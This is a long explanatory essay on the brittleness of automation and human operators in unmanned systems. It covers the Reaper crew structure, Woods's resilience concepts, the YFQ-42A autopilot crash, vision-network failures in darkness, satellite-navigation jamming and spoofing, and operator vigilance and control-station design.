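# Brittleness of People and Automation in Unmanned Systems, and the Case for Designing for Both

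## Unmanned systems, the people who run them, and what brittleness means

An unmanned system is a vehicle with nobody aboard, together with the software, data links, control stations and people that run it. The vehicle can be an aircraft, a car, a boat or a ground robot. "Uncrewed" means the same thing, and both words are slightly misleading, since only the vehicle is empty. People plan the trip, watch it, repair the vehicle afterwards and have to take over when the software cannot handle a situation. Engineers have worried since the 1980s about relying on people to take over. The software may fail abruptly in unfamiliar conditions, and the person may fail as well, partly because of how the software has shaped the job.

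### The crew of an uncrewed aircraft

The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone that the US Air Force flies, shows what an unmanned system includes. According to Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, a full system consists of several aircraft, a ground control station, a satellite link, spare equipment, and operations and maintenance crews for missions that run around the clock. A pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, while a second crew member operates the sensors. The "unit cost" of $56.5 million in the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2025) covers four aircraft, a control station and the satellite link. Automation and procedures are also parts of the system, though they are easy to overlook. Automation is the software and hardware that do a task without step-by-step human control. Procedures set out who does what and what happens when the data link drops.

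Official definitions differ on whether an unmanned aircraft system includes the people who operate it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), an archived doctrine manual, includes the personnel who control the aircraft along with the equipment and the network. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *What is an unmanned aircraft system (UAS)?* lists only the aircraft and the equipment for operating it. The difference matters for testing, because a system defined as equipment alone can pass every test without an ordinary operator ever using it.

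On an ordinary Reaper mission, a crew at an airfield near the operation launches the aircraft using a radio link that needs a clear line of sight. A second crew in the United States then flies the rest of the mission by satellite, and the local crew takes the aircraft back for landing. The 178th Wing, an Air National Guard unit, describes this split as standard practice, because it keeps most of the staff at home. Even a routine flight with no faults therefore includes two handovers of control between distant crews.

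Instead of steering by hand during the long middle stretch, the pilot can enter waypoints, which are positions on a map, and the autopilot flies from one to the next. Steering is then under supervisory control, which means that a computer does the task while a person sets the goals, watches and intervenes. The crew still chooses where to look and whether to fire, so one aircraft can be under several kinds of control at the same time. Cummings and Thornburg point out in *Paying Attention to the Man behind the Curtain* that operators using supervisory control reach the physical machine only through the automation, so they have little chance of knowing about anything the automation does not sense or display.

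Newer designs give the software more of the work. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* describes a demonstration for journalists in which the American company Anduril put one operator in charge of four simulated or experimental defending drones. The operator ordered one drone to leave the formation and intercept an intruder. The other three closed the gap without instruction, and the interceptor fired only after the operator gave permission.

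### Cliffs and slopes

Every component has a design envelope, the range of conditions in which its designers meant it to work. An automatic landing system's envelope might include a maximum crosswind, a minimum visibility and a working set of sensors. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, defines brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past its boundaries. He adds that these boundaries can be sharp or blurred, can move over time, and are often not where the people in charge believe they are.

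A graph makes the idea easier to hold. Put the severity of conditions on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical one. A brittle system traces a high, flat line that drops off a cliff, and a less brittle one traces a somewhat lower line that slopes away gently. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, in *Brittle System Analysis* (1999), drew this pair of curves and borrowed the vocabulary of materials science to describe them. Hardness (H) is the level of performance within tolerance, and ductility (D) is the level outside it. Brittleness is the ratio H/D. They then wrote the value of a design to its user as

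Utility = P(inside) × H × U(inside) + P(outside) × D × U(outside)

where P is the probability of being inside or outside the tolerance and U is how much the user cares about performance there.

A sensible designer might choose a brittle system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the brittle system scores 100 inside its envelope and zero outside, while a less brittle one scores 90 inside and 60 outside. If conditions leave the envelope 1% of the time and the user values a point equally in both regions, the brittle system averages 99 and the other 89.7. The brittle system stays ahead until conditions fall outside the envelope about one time in seven. But if the aircraft might crash during that 1%, the user may value performance there more. The less brittle system becomes the better choice once a point outside the envelope is worth more than about 16.5 times a point inside it.

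The calculation requires P(outside), which is usually unknown. Woods regards events at the boundary as failures of the designers' model of the world, not as misjudgments of how often a known event occurs. Bush and colleagues complained that engineers rarely examined the region outside tolerance. They also warned that more efficient but more sensitive components can raise a system's performance within its operating range while making it less ductile. In their simulation of four linked components, one component's performance improved over part of the range while the output of the whole chain got worse. Their examples came from communications networks, so the simulation illustrates the idea but does not measure the brittleness of any drone.

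A component can therefore be both very reliable and very brittle. Reliability is its success rate in the conditions it has met. Imagine a landing system that succeeds in 9,999 of every 10,000 landings in moderate wind and fails every time in strong wind. If it was tested only in moderate wind, its record is 99.99%, with no sign that it fails in strong wind. More landings in moderate wind would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't show how the system performs in strong wind. Woods also argues in *Resilience is a Verb*, a set of slides for the FAA, that systems can be reliable and brittle at once.

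Robustness and graceful extensibility are two different remedies for brittleness. Robustness is the ability to keep working acceptably across a stated range of disturbances, including component failures and human errors. A designer achieves it by listing the disturbances and extending the range the system can handle before its performance collapses. Graceful extensibility is Woods's term for the capacity to stretch performance when a surprise falls outside that range, by bringing in new resources, responses or priorities. Listing disturbances doesn't help with such surprises because they are, by definition, not on the list.

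People often call both of these "resilience", along with two other things. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, engineering, separated the meanings, and Eisenberg, in *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, illustrates them with a power grid:

- Rebound is getting back to normal after damage, as when repair crews travel out to fix broken equipment.
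- Robustness is carrying on through hazards that planners foresaw, as when composite poles keep the lines up in a storm.
- Graceful extensibility is stretching to cover what they did not foresee. Backup generators do this in a blackout, though nobody would want to rely on them for long.
- Sustained adaptability is being able to keep changing over the long run, for example by adding small local grids that serve new needs.

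Making a system less likely to fail can make it harder to restore when it does. Eisenberg notes that composite poles survive more storms than wooden ones but cost more and are harder to replace when they break.

Woods has also tried to make brittleness measurable before a system collapses. This means tracking how close the system is to saturation, the point at which current demands use up all its capacity to respond. A system near saturation may look fine because it is still meeting every demand, but it has little capacity left for the next one. On this account, a system is brittle when it has too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation.

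### Can a person be brittle?

Woods applies the word mainly to systems and organizations, so applying it to a single operator needs a separate definition. An operator is brittle when they perform well across the ordinary range of the job but their performance drops sharply outside it. The horizontal axis of the graph then represents workload and surprise. An operator with too little to do becomes inattentive and fails to respond to an alarm that an alert person would have caught. When there is too much to do, the operator starts dropping tasks, sometimes important ones. A surprised operator is wrong about what the aircraft is doing, and makes matters worse by taking actions that would be correct if they were right. Whether performance drops suddenly or only declines steeply has to be tested for each of these conditions, because the answer may differ between them.

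Some of the supervisor's brittleness comes from the machine. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that continuously monitoring a reliable system dulls attention and sensitivity to anything abnormal. If that is right, making the automation more reliable can bring its supervisor closer to failure.

There is a good objection to calling people brittle, and most of it comes from Woods's own work. In a conference lecture, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility*, Woods (2021) argues that systems as designed are more brittle than their owners realize, yet fail less often than that would suggest, because people in various roles adapt to fill the gaps. Some of those people improvise the extensibility that the machine lacks. In his FAA slides, he also rejects blaming poor responses on staff who did not follow the rules of their role. On this view, "brittle operator" is close to a new name for "human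 error", and the term could encourage designers to remove the one adaptable part of the system.

The objection is right about people in general, but it is less damaging to a claim about particular jobs. The same pilot can improvise well on a busy night and miss a warning in the sixth quiet hour of a shift. The two situations differ mostly in workload, displays and staffing, all of which somebody chose. So it makes more sense to call the role brittle when a normal person fills it than to call the person brittle. Mixed results from the field fit this reading. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) recounts a comparison by Robinson and colleagues of human-robot teams with fully autonomous teams in search and rescue. The operators, all experts, helped when they redirected robots to cover ground better or cross difficult terrain, but at other times their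 interventions were unnecessary or harmful.

### From expert systems to drones

Concern about brittleness predates the drones. In a timeline of the field, Woods lists expert systems, which apply rules drawn from human specialists, among the technologies of the 1980s, and "brittle machines" and "clumsy automation" among the research findings. He dates his own warnings about brittleness to 1987. He complains that people have usually answered that the next advance in AI or control theory will remove the problem.

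This use of "brittleness" spread unevenly. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), a review of terms for critical infrastructure, credits Woods with coining it, although Bush and colleagues had defined it for engineered systems years before the papers the glossary cites. A 2021 literature search for the glossary found 64 articles matching "resilience" and "brittle", and all but three concerned materials, construction mechanics or ecology.

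Military planners took up the idea of brittleness more readily. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found brittleness "resident in many current designs" and blamed it for severely limiting the benefits of autonomy. Optimizing a system for situations its designers understand makes it more precise in those situations but more brittle in others, and the task force found that programs often made this tradeoff without noticing. It thought the military was using too little automation, including automatic landing and automatic return after a lost link, but insisted that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level. It also wanted the Pentagon to stop ranking vehicles by "levels of autonomy", because this drew attention to the computer and away from how computer and operator work together.

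Three years later, the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of its chief scientist, Mica Endsley, similarly concluded that "most automation to date has suffered from brittleness". The first of the five challenges it listed was the difficulty of making autonomy software robust enough to run without human intervention and oversight. It described brittle automation as working well in the situations its programmers covered and needing a person for all others. This differs slightly from Woods's definition because it leaves out the suddenness of the collapse and includes the human fallback. The office expected better software to reduce the need for intervention but not eliminate it, because more complex hardware and software bring more faults and an enemy will create situations that no designer considered.

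These statements should be given somewhat less weight. Woods advised the Board's task force, so its agreement with him is not independent confirmation. The Air Force document was advisory and never official policy. Both documents, from 2012 and 2015, also predate a decade of progress in machine learning and may not describe what current software can do. The concern persists, at least among systems engineers. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), of the firm Synoptix, still describe planning for every operational case as a challenge in high-stakes systems with AI components, and they add that stress on the operator, such as having little time to decide, makes failure more likely.

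### The argument for designing for both

Larwood and colleagues put the machine's problem and the operator's problem side by side. So did the organizers of *Making Brittle Technologies Useful*, a panel of human factors researchers, who asked how a system's design affects people's performance once conditions exceed the technology's "competence envelope". Stated in full, the case for treating the two together has four premises, the last of which follows from the others:

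1. Automation is brittle. It works well inside its design envelope and can fail suddenly outside it.
2. The human fallback is brittle too. An operator who performs well on a normal day may perform badly when bored, overloaded or surprised, which is often when the automation needs help.
3. The two failures are not independent. The conditions that defeat the automation, or the automation's own behavior, also make the operator more likely to fail, as when a planning program gives bad advice to the person checking it.
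4. Therefore engineers must specify and test robustness for the whole system, with people and automation together.

A reader who accepts the first two premises but rejects the third may see no reason to change how the industry tests. Suppose the automation fails on one flight in 1,000 and the operator fails to recover one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen on one flight in 100,000, and a manufacturer could reasonably test the software and the operators separately and multiply the failure rates. But suppose the conditions that make the software fail also leave the operator unable to recover half the time. Both then fail on one flight in 2,000, which is fifty times as often, and testing them separately would not reveal this.

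The first premise would matter much less if software came to handle such a wide range of conditions that vehicles hardly ever left the envelope. The second would weaken if training, better displays or larger crews made operators dependable at the moments that count. A reader who accepts the first three premises may still object to the effort the fourth requires, because testing a whole system means putting real crews through rare and unpleasant conditions, in addition to analyzing hazards during design. Past experience gives some reason to doubt that this will change quickly. Cummings observes in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that engineers recognized the problem of dividing work between people and computers more than sixty years earlier and have made little progress on it since.

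## How automation fails when conditions leave its design envelope

Automation that fails outside its design envelope is often doing exactly what its designers programmed it to do. They built assumptions about the vehicle or its surroundings into the software as numbers or rules. When one of these assumptions stops being true, the software keeps acting on it as before. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, traces concern about this problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about "literal-minded" machines. Such a machine cannot detect whether its model matches the world, so actions that suit the model may be disastrous in reality.

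The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a crewed airliner, show how a design assumption can lead to the loss of an aircraft. The designers assumed that one sensor, which measured the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air, was reliable enough to act on. They wrote a rule that pushed the nose down whenever that angle read too high, without comparing the reading with that of the aircraft's second sensor. In 2018 and 2019, false readings triggered the rule repeatedly on two aircraft that were flying at normal angles, and 346 people died. A British Army Watchkeeper drone crashed in a similar way after its software wrongly registered that it had landed.

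### The YFQ-42A crash

The YFQ-42A is a jet drone that General Atomics builds for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which seeks semi-autonomous drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot. On 6 April 2026, at about 1 p.m., one of the test aircraft crashed after takeoff from a company-owned airport in the California desert and was destroyed. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) reported no injuries and announced a pause in flight testing. Six weeks later, the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the drone's weight and center of gravity.

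The autopilot was a new design. The company's president, David Alexander, told Trimble (2026) in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that its standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties, on long-endurance drones that do not maneuver hard. The YFQ-42A needed "more of a fighter autopilot", one that can make sharp turns without overstressing the airframe. The new autopilot had flown about 43 times.

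Trimble describes the new autopilot as a "non-linear inversion" design. Autopilots of this type work backwards from the motion they have to produce, using a model of the aircraft to calculate the control movement that should produce it. In a simplified form, for the motion that raises or lowers the nose:

control movement = (commanded acceleration − f′) / g

Here f′ is the model's prediction of how fast the nose would accelerate up or down with the controls in neutral, and g is the effect of one unit of control movement. If the true value is f, the result is:

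actual acceleration = commanded acceleration + (f − f′)

Any error in the model therefore directly affects the aircraft's motion. Weight and center of gravity, the point at which the aircraft balances, both affect f. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 4,000 kg aircraft balances 10 cm further back than its autopilot has calculated. In level flight, the lift then tips the nose up as strongly as a 400 kg weight hung one meter behind the balance point would. Motion sensors normally let an autopilot correct such errors, but just after takeoff, an aircraft is slow, which weakens its controls, and has little height in which to recover.

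Neither Alexander's interview nor the company's announcements explained where the wrong value came from. Someone may have entered incorrect loading figures, a fuel sensor may have misread, or the formula may have been wrong, and each would call for a different remedy. The company also did not give the size of the error, describe how the aircraft moved before it hit the ground, or say whether an operator could have seen the problem in time to act. The crash is therefore good evidence that the autopilot was brittle, but it can't be used to judge the person supervising it.

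Conditions may not have left the envelope the designers had in mind. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programs, said "we pushed the envelope, identified a risk", according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*. But any autopilot has to handle a takeoff at whatever weight and balance the aircraft has. If this was an ordinary takeoff, the real envelope was smaller than the designers believed, the kind of misjudged boundary Woods warns about.

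After a joint review with the Air Force, General Atomics changed the software, and flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash. Helfrich defended the episode as a deliberate choice to accept risk in testing rather than in operations. This policy is reasonable, since the fault destroyed an aircraft over a company airfield rather than in combat beside a crewed fighter. But testing only finds faults that appear within the number of flights available. Even 43 flights without a loss would rule out, with 95% confidence, only loss rates above about 7% per flight. The program has still moved on quickly. Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December, in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, that a YFQ-42A had fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

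The crash should not count against the drone's "AI pilot". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026), the AI pilot is separate mission software that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing to choose maneuvers. The autopilot underneath it handles the basics of flying.

### Confident networks and unfamiliar images

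Neural networks that recognize objects also depend on assumptions, but these come from the training examples and nobody writes them down. A network trained only on daylight pictures in effect depends on daylight, but engineers cannot look up that assumption because it is spread across millions of parameters.

Such a network can be wrong and report high confidence because of how it calculates confidence. It computes a score z for each category it has learned, then usually converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

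confidence in category i = exp(zᵢ) / sum of exp(z) over all categories

The network's confidence percentages always add up to 100%, so the known categories share all of the confidence, even when the object belongs to none of them. If two categories score 6 and 1, the first gets 99.3% of the confidence. If a strange image pushes the scores to 12 and 2, that share rises to 99.995%. The formula doesn't measure how closely the image resembles the training examples. Training forces the scores to be sensible on those examples but constrains them much less on other images.

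In the best-known demonstration, from 2017, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues used a few pieces of tape to make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, described the attack at a workshop whose proceedings include the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018). She concluded that such vision was still too "brittle" for systems that must be certified as safe for people.

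That result is now nine years old, and newer driving models cope better with at least some altered signs. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) put snow, stickers and other textures on stop signs in a driving simulator. Three of the four strongest models tested were unaffected. The fourth, SimLingo, committed stop-sign violations in 33% of the scenarios, up from 6%, but it still recognized the signs and merely stopped too far from the line. No attacker had optimized these textures against the models, so the test doesn't show that the 2017 weakness is gone.

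Darkness remains a serious problem for at least some drone vision. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested three detection networks on the job of finding missing people in aerial photographs. They trained the networks on clear images, fixed the confidence threshold for reporting a person, and then darkened the test images in three steps. On photographs of wilderness taken from high altitude, the share of people found fell as follows:

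| Light remaining | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11 | RT-DETR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 74.5% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| 33% | 45.1% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 13% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The network that did best in full light lost performance most abruptly as the light dimmed, while the one that did worst declined more gradually. That order is not general, because on a second set of photographs, taken from lower down, RT-DETR beat YOLOv11 at the two milder levels of darkness. All three networks still found nobody at the darkest level, which the researchers compare to dim dusk. Lowering the confidence threshold would not have helped, since a measure that covers every possible threshold also fell almost to zero.

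Here the network fails by discarding every candidate below the threshold and returning an empty picture, so it shows no false confidence. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an operator then cannot tell a place with nobody in it from one where the detector has stopped working. Sun glare on water had the opposite effect on Faster R-CNN, raising its false alarms on the lower-altitude pictures from 33 to 655.

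Most of these conditions were simulated, but real photographs gave a similar result. One network found 2 of 759 people in 300 night-time drone images. Darkness only partly explains this, because the images showed city streets and the network had trained on staged rescue scenes. Extra training on moderately dark images raised detection at the darkest simulated level from zero to between 6% and 19%, and raised the count on the real night images from 2 people to 4. The researchers trained the networks themselves on a single consumer graphics card, so the figures do not describe any particular commercial search drone, which might also carry a thermal camera. They still support the simple precaution of measuring the light during the flight and warning the operator when it is too low.

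Driving models often lose much less performance when only the image quality changes. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), severe simulated darkness raised one model's average collision rate from 0.29% to 0.54%, which is nearly double but still below 1%. Most of that increase had already appeared at the mildest level of darkness, where the rate was 0.49%. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), further training cut a model's average drop in score under five kinds of image corruption from 0.98 to 0.48 points, on scores of around 90. These averages can hide a single bad decision; under blur, for example, another model in the same tests planned a path that ended in a collision.

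Unfamiliar situations reduce performance more than poor images do. Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of simulated routes, each pair identical except for one change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned driving models fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. The losses depended on the type of change. Among the four strongest models, a combined score for driving quality and success fell by 7.2% when the right response was still to slow down or stop for something that looked different, but by 53.6% when the models needed behavior they had rarely seen, such as waiting behind a complete blockage.

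The most extreme test put a large wall across the road. In four of the five cases, the wall had a full-size picture of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to zero, including one with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and should detect a wall whatever is printed on it.

Automation can fail even when it perceives its surroundings correctly. PlanT 2.0, a model that receives the true positions of objects directly from the simulator, still lost 69.5% of its score on blocked roads. It handled a construction site perfectly but scored zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign in place, apparently because it had learned to change lanes in response to cones. In a similar example from Schraagen (2024), a self-driving car detects pigeons correctly but lacks a human driver's knowledge of how they behave, so it may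 brake hard and cause a rear-end collision.

The same benchmark included a conventional program with hand-written rules, which completed 95.3% of the changed routes. This shows that the routes were solvable, but it is a poor argument for going back to rules, because the researchers had extended the program in advance to cover their new scenarios. They limit their claims to the simulator, and the size of the losses on a real road could be quite different.

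### Losing satellite navigation

A vehicle with a correct model of itself and well-trained perception can still fail if an input disappears or becomes false. In satellite navigation, for example, a receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of very weak radio signals. Jamming drowns those signals in noise, so the receiver reports no position, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver keeps reporting a position, but a wrong one.

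Jamming is easier to notice. The vehicle can fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates movement by adding up measured accelerations and so also adds up their errors. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of roughly ½bt² after time t. If b is 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the estimate is off by 18 meters after one minute and 1.8 kilometers after ten.

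When conditions leave the design envelope, the automation's response depends on a rule that its designers chose beforehand. A ground robot can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, and if it circles while it waits, the wind carries the circle along. A multirotor drone can hover, but it drifts without a position measurement. Returning home also requires a position measurement. Landing immediately does not, but it is safe only if the ground below is clear. Bad weather can make several of these options worse at once. According to *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025), it can disconnect the data link and make precise positioning harder, while cold reduces the battery's efficiency.

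Spoofing is more dangerous than a failure that stops the vehicle, because the autopilot keeps steering. Suppose a drone is exactly on its route, but false navigation signals indicate that it is 200 meters to the east. The autopilot steers 200 meters west to correct an error that does not exist. The operator's map then shows the drone back on course, although it may be heading for a hill or a border.

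Comparing the satellite position with the inertial estimate detects a sudden jump. A slow shift is harder to detect because the check has to allow for the inertial system's own drift. With the drift in the example above, it would have to allow a difference of 1.8 kilometers after ten minutes. False signals that moved the position by half a meter per second would have moved it only 300 meters by then, so the check would not detect them. An independent source, such as a camera that matches the ground to a stored map, makes the deception harder, but the camera has its own design envelope and may be of little use over the sea or in fog.

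### Does better automation remove the edge?

Woods has argued for decades that more capable technology moves a system's limits but does not remove them, because every system has finite resources and the world around it changes. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, he adds that events will sooner or later reach those limits, wherever they are. He also warns that greater capability makes the consequences larger when software goes wrong, because people delegate more to it.

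A natural reply is that an edge hardly matters if vehicles almost never reach it. A simple product makes the disagreement easier to see:

expected losses = exposure × P(outside) × P(loss once outside)

Exposure can be the number of flights in a year. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 flights a year, each with a 1% chance of leaving the envelope, and a flight that leaves it has a 10% chance of losing the aircraft. The fleet then loses ten aircraft a year on average. If better software cuts the chance of leaving the envelope to 0.1%, it loses one. The envelope still has limits, but this is a large and worthwhile improvement.

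Suppose the owner flies ten times as often because the software is better. The fleet is back to ten losses a year, even though each flight is ten times safer. This is progress if the goal is to lower the risk per flight, but not if it is to reduce the number of wrecks. More delegation can also increase the harm each loss does, which multiplying the number of flights by the loss rate leaves out because it counts every loss as equal.

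There is evidence that the envelope can be widened. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) found that, in simulated driving tests, controllers built on large pretrained vision models stayed above 85% when three conditions changed, while those without such models fell below 50%. The weaker controllers resemble the brittle machine that Woods describes, but the stronger group's results suggest that much of this brittleness can be avoided. The study also found that switching from rural to urban roads, or from day to night, reduced performance by about 31%, compared with about 7% for light rain. A vehicle's envelope can therefore be much wider for some changes than for others, which a single robustness score would not show.

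In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods cites the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the Texas energy collapse of 2021 as examples of continuing brittle failure. These examples show that well-resourced systems still collapse at their boundaries, but not how often this happens or whether the rate is falling. Neither was a failure of autonomous vehicles.

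His better argument concerns P(outside), the middle term of the product. If events beyond the boundary are ones the designers did not anticipate in their model, as Woods holds, past flights may give a poor estimate of this probability. Even without that difficulty, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in 10,000 leaves the envelope takes about 30,000 consecutive flights inside it, all under conditions like those of future flights.

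Owners rarely keep conditions the same for that long, since a main reason to buy better automation is to do something harder with it. General Atomics had hundreds of thousands of sorties on an autopilot designed for gentle flying, but when the Air Force wanted a fighter, the company built a new autopilot, whose sortie count started at zero. The wide-envelope reply is therefore strongest for a vehicle that repeats the same job in a well-mapped area, such as a delivery drone on fixed routes. It is much weaker for a military drone, because the enemy is actively looking for conditions the drone can't handle.

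Designers can reduce the last term of the product, the chance of a loss once the aircraft is outside the envelope, without predicting every surprise. Halving it saves as many aircraft as halving the chance of leaving the envelope. One way to reduce it is runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides the main controller near a safety limit. On many unmanned systems today, though, this term depends largely on whether an operator notices the problem and responds correctly in time.

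## How remote operators fail: boredom, missing cues and confusing controls

An operator has to notice a failure before responding to it, and people get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have studied it since the 1940s. *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) summarizes earlier experiments in which it appeared within half an hour, or within five minutes when the task was very demanding.

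Researchers still dispute the cause. According to the resource theory, sustained attention is hard work that drains a limited supply of mental resources. Others put more weight on boredom, which leads people with little to do to stop trying. Even a fully alert observer also detects a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. An observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report a target only when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely with a target present as without one, where p is the share of images that contain a target. That ratio is 9 if one image in ten has a target and 999 if one in 1,000 does, so at the lower rate the observer will dismiss most faint targets. This policy is sensible only when a miss does no more harm than a false alarm, which is seldom true of a warning on an aircraft.

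### Supervising drones with little to do

Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 psychology students each supervise four simulated drones for two hours, with something to do about every thirty seconds. In the hardest task, they looked at pictures of friendly and enemy tanks that differed slightly in size and gun length. Software marked the tanks it classified as enemies, and the student approved or refused the strike. The software was right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% for the other.

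With the worse software, accuracy on the tank task stayed steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last fifteen minutes. At the lowest point, the effect size was almost 2; researchers usually consider 0.8 large. The group with the better software had a smaller and shorter decline. Students did better at an easier task, counting green diamonds on a map, and those with the better software returned to their starting accuracy in the second hour. In both tasks, students left more pictures unopened after the first 45 minutes.

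Exhaustion alone doesn't easily explain the late recovery, because the workload had not eased. The students could see on the map that the drones were close to the end of their routes, and Wohleber et al. suggest that this prompted a final burst of effort. Wohleber et al. had also expected tired students to rely more on the software, but in the tank task the students accepted its recommendations less often over time, perhaps because checking the software had become another chore.

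In this experiment, the decline was smaller with the better software, which seems to contradict the idea that more reliable automation makes a worse supervisor. But even the better software gave about one wrong recommendation per task every fifteen minutes, which is enough to keep a person on guard. The experiment doesn't cover automation that fails too rarely to do this, such as an autopilot that fails once in thousands of flights.

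The students were also untrained, so it helps that Kelley and colleagues tested 22 US Army soldiers in a drone simulator. The soldiers' performance at detecting targets began to fall after 15 minutes and leveled off by 45, whether they handled 4 events a minute or 19. The researchers tried two remedies, a second task and a bright-light visor, and found too little evidence to support either. The pandemic had reduced the number of participants, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The soldiers had also gone without caffeine for at least 16 hours, which few real crews would do. Still, the decline began within the first hour in both experiments, and Army drone operators often work eight-hour shifts.

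Real missions can be much quieter than either simulation. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, ran four-hour sessions in which a team of simulated vehicles needed operator input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half of the time. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the second-best, who scored only 1% lower, was distracted for almost a third of it. He regularly switched his attention between the task and other things, so he noticed when the vehicles needed input. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time.

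In a thesis on the same experiment, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) concluded that low workload did not necessarily reduce performance. Operators found things to do and stayed busy for much more of the time than the mission required. The busier ones were better at finding and destroying targets, but they interfered with the automation's tracking, much like some of the search-and-rescue experts described earlier.

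The danger of distraction depends on both how long the operator looks away and how quickly problems become serious. An operator who checks the screen every twenty seconds can catch a problem that takes minutes to become serious, but will often be too late for one that takes five seconds.

All of these experiments are at least six years old and used less capable software than today's. Better software probably gives operators less to do, which makes the job more like the four-hour sessions than the busier ones.

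### Flying without being there

A pilot in a cockpit can hear the engine change pitch, feel the aircraft sink and see the ground pass at the edge of the window. McCauley and Matsangas (2004), in *Human Systems Integration and Automation Issues in Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, point out that a crew on the ground gets no noise, vibration or sense of motion, and sees less of the terrain, the weather and other aircraft. A remote pilot may notice an engine problem only when looking at the instrument that shows it.

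The picture on the screen is also out of date. Even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act on it, according to an article in Technology and Society. Control by satellite adds at least 0.48 seconds. A radio signal takes 0.12 seconds to reach a geostationary satellite, which is about 36,000 km up. The video goes up to the satellite and down to the pilot, and the command returns the same way, so the signals cover that distance four times. Compressing the video and processing the command take further time. A correction therefore takes effect about a second after the error that prompted it.

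A simple model shows what this does to manual flying. Let x be the aircraft's distance from the correct path, and suppose the pilot corrects in proportion to what x was τ seconds ago:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

Here k measures how firmly the pilot corrects. The aircraft returns to the path without overshooting only if kτ is below about 0.37. If kτ is above about 1.57, each swing is bigger than the last. Doubling the delay τ from half a second to a full second therefore halves how firmly the pilot can safely correct. Near the runway, a pilot who reacts to a gust as firmly as they would in a cockpit may set off swings that crash the aircraft.

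Satellite delay is a good reason for a local crew with a direct radio link to handle takeoffs and landings, as Reaper crews do. A direct link removes the delay the satellite adds, but the pilot still can't feel the aircraft sinking and sees the runway only through a camera.

The US Army avoided the problem by landing its drones with onboard software, which needs no satellite link to correct the flight path. In 2009 John Young, the departing head of Pentagon acquisition, criticized the Air Force for having pilots land the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, according to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009). The Air Force had lost 65 of the 195 Predators it had bought since 1994 in serious accidents, and 15% of those accidents happened during landing.

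Landing accounted for 15% of the accidents, though it takes only a few minutes of a flight that can last most of a day. But crewed aircraft also have many of their accidents near the runway, so the figure doesn't show how much the operator's distance from the aircraft contributed. It does show that automatic landing would not have prevented most of the accidents.

### Control stations that invite mistakes

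Operators can also notice a problem, understand it and then use the wrong control. The best-known examples come from the Predator. *An Adaptive Automation Approach for UAV UI Concept Development* (O'Hara and Michelson, 2017), a set of conference slides from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, lists several. Turning on the autopilot took 22 steps, warnings were several layers down in the displays, and one pilot lost a $4.5 million aircraft by selecting the engine kill switch instead of the landing gear switch.

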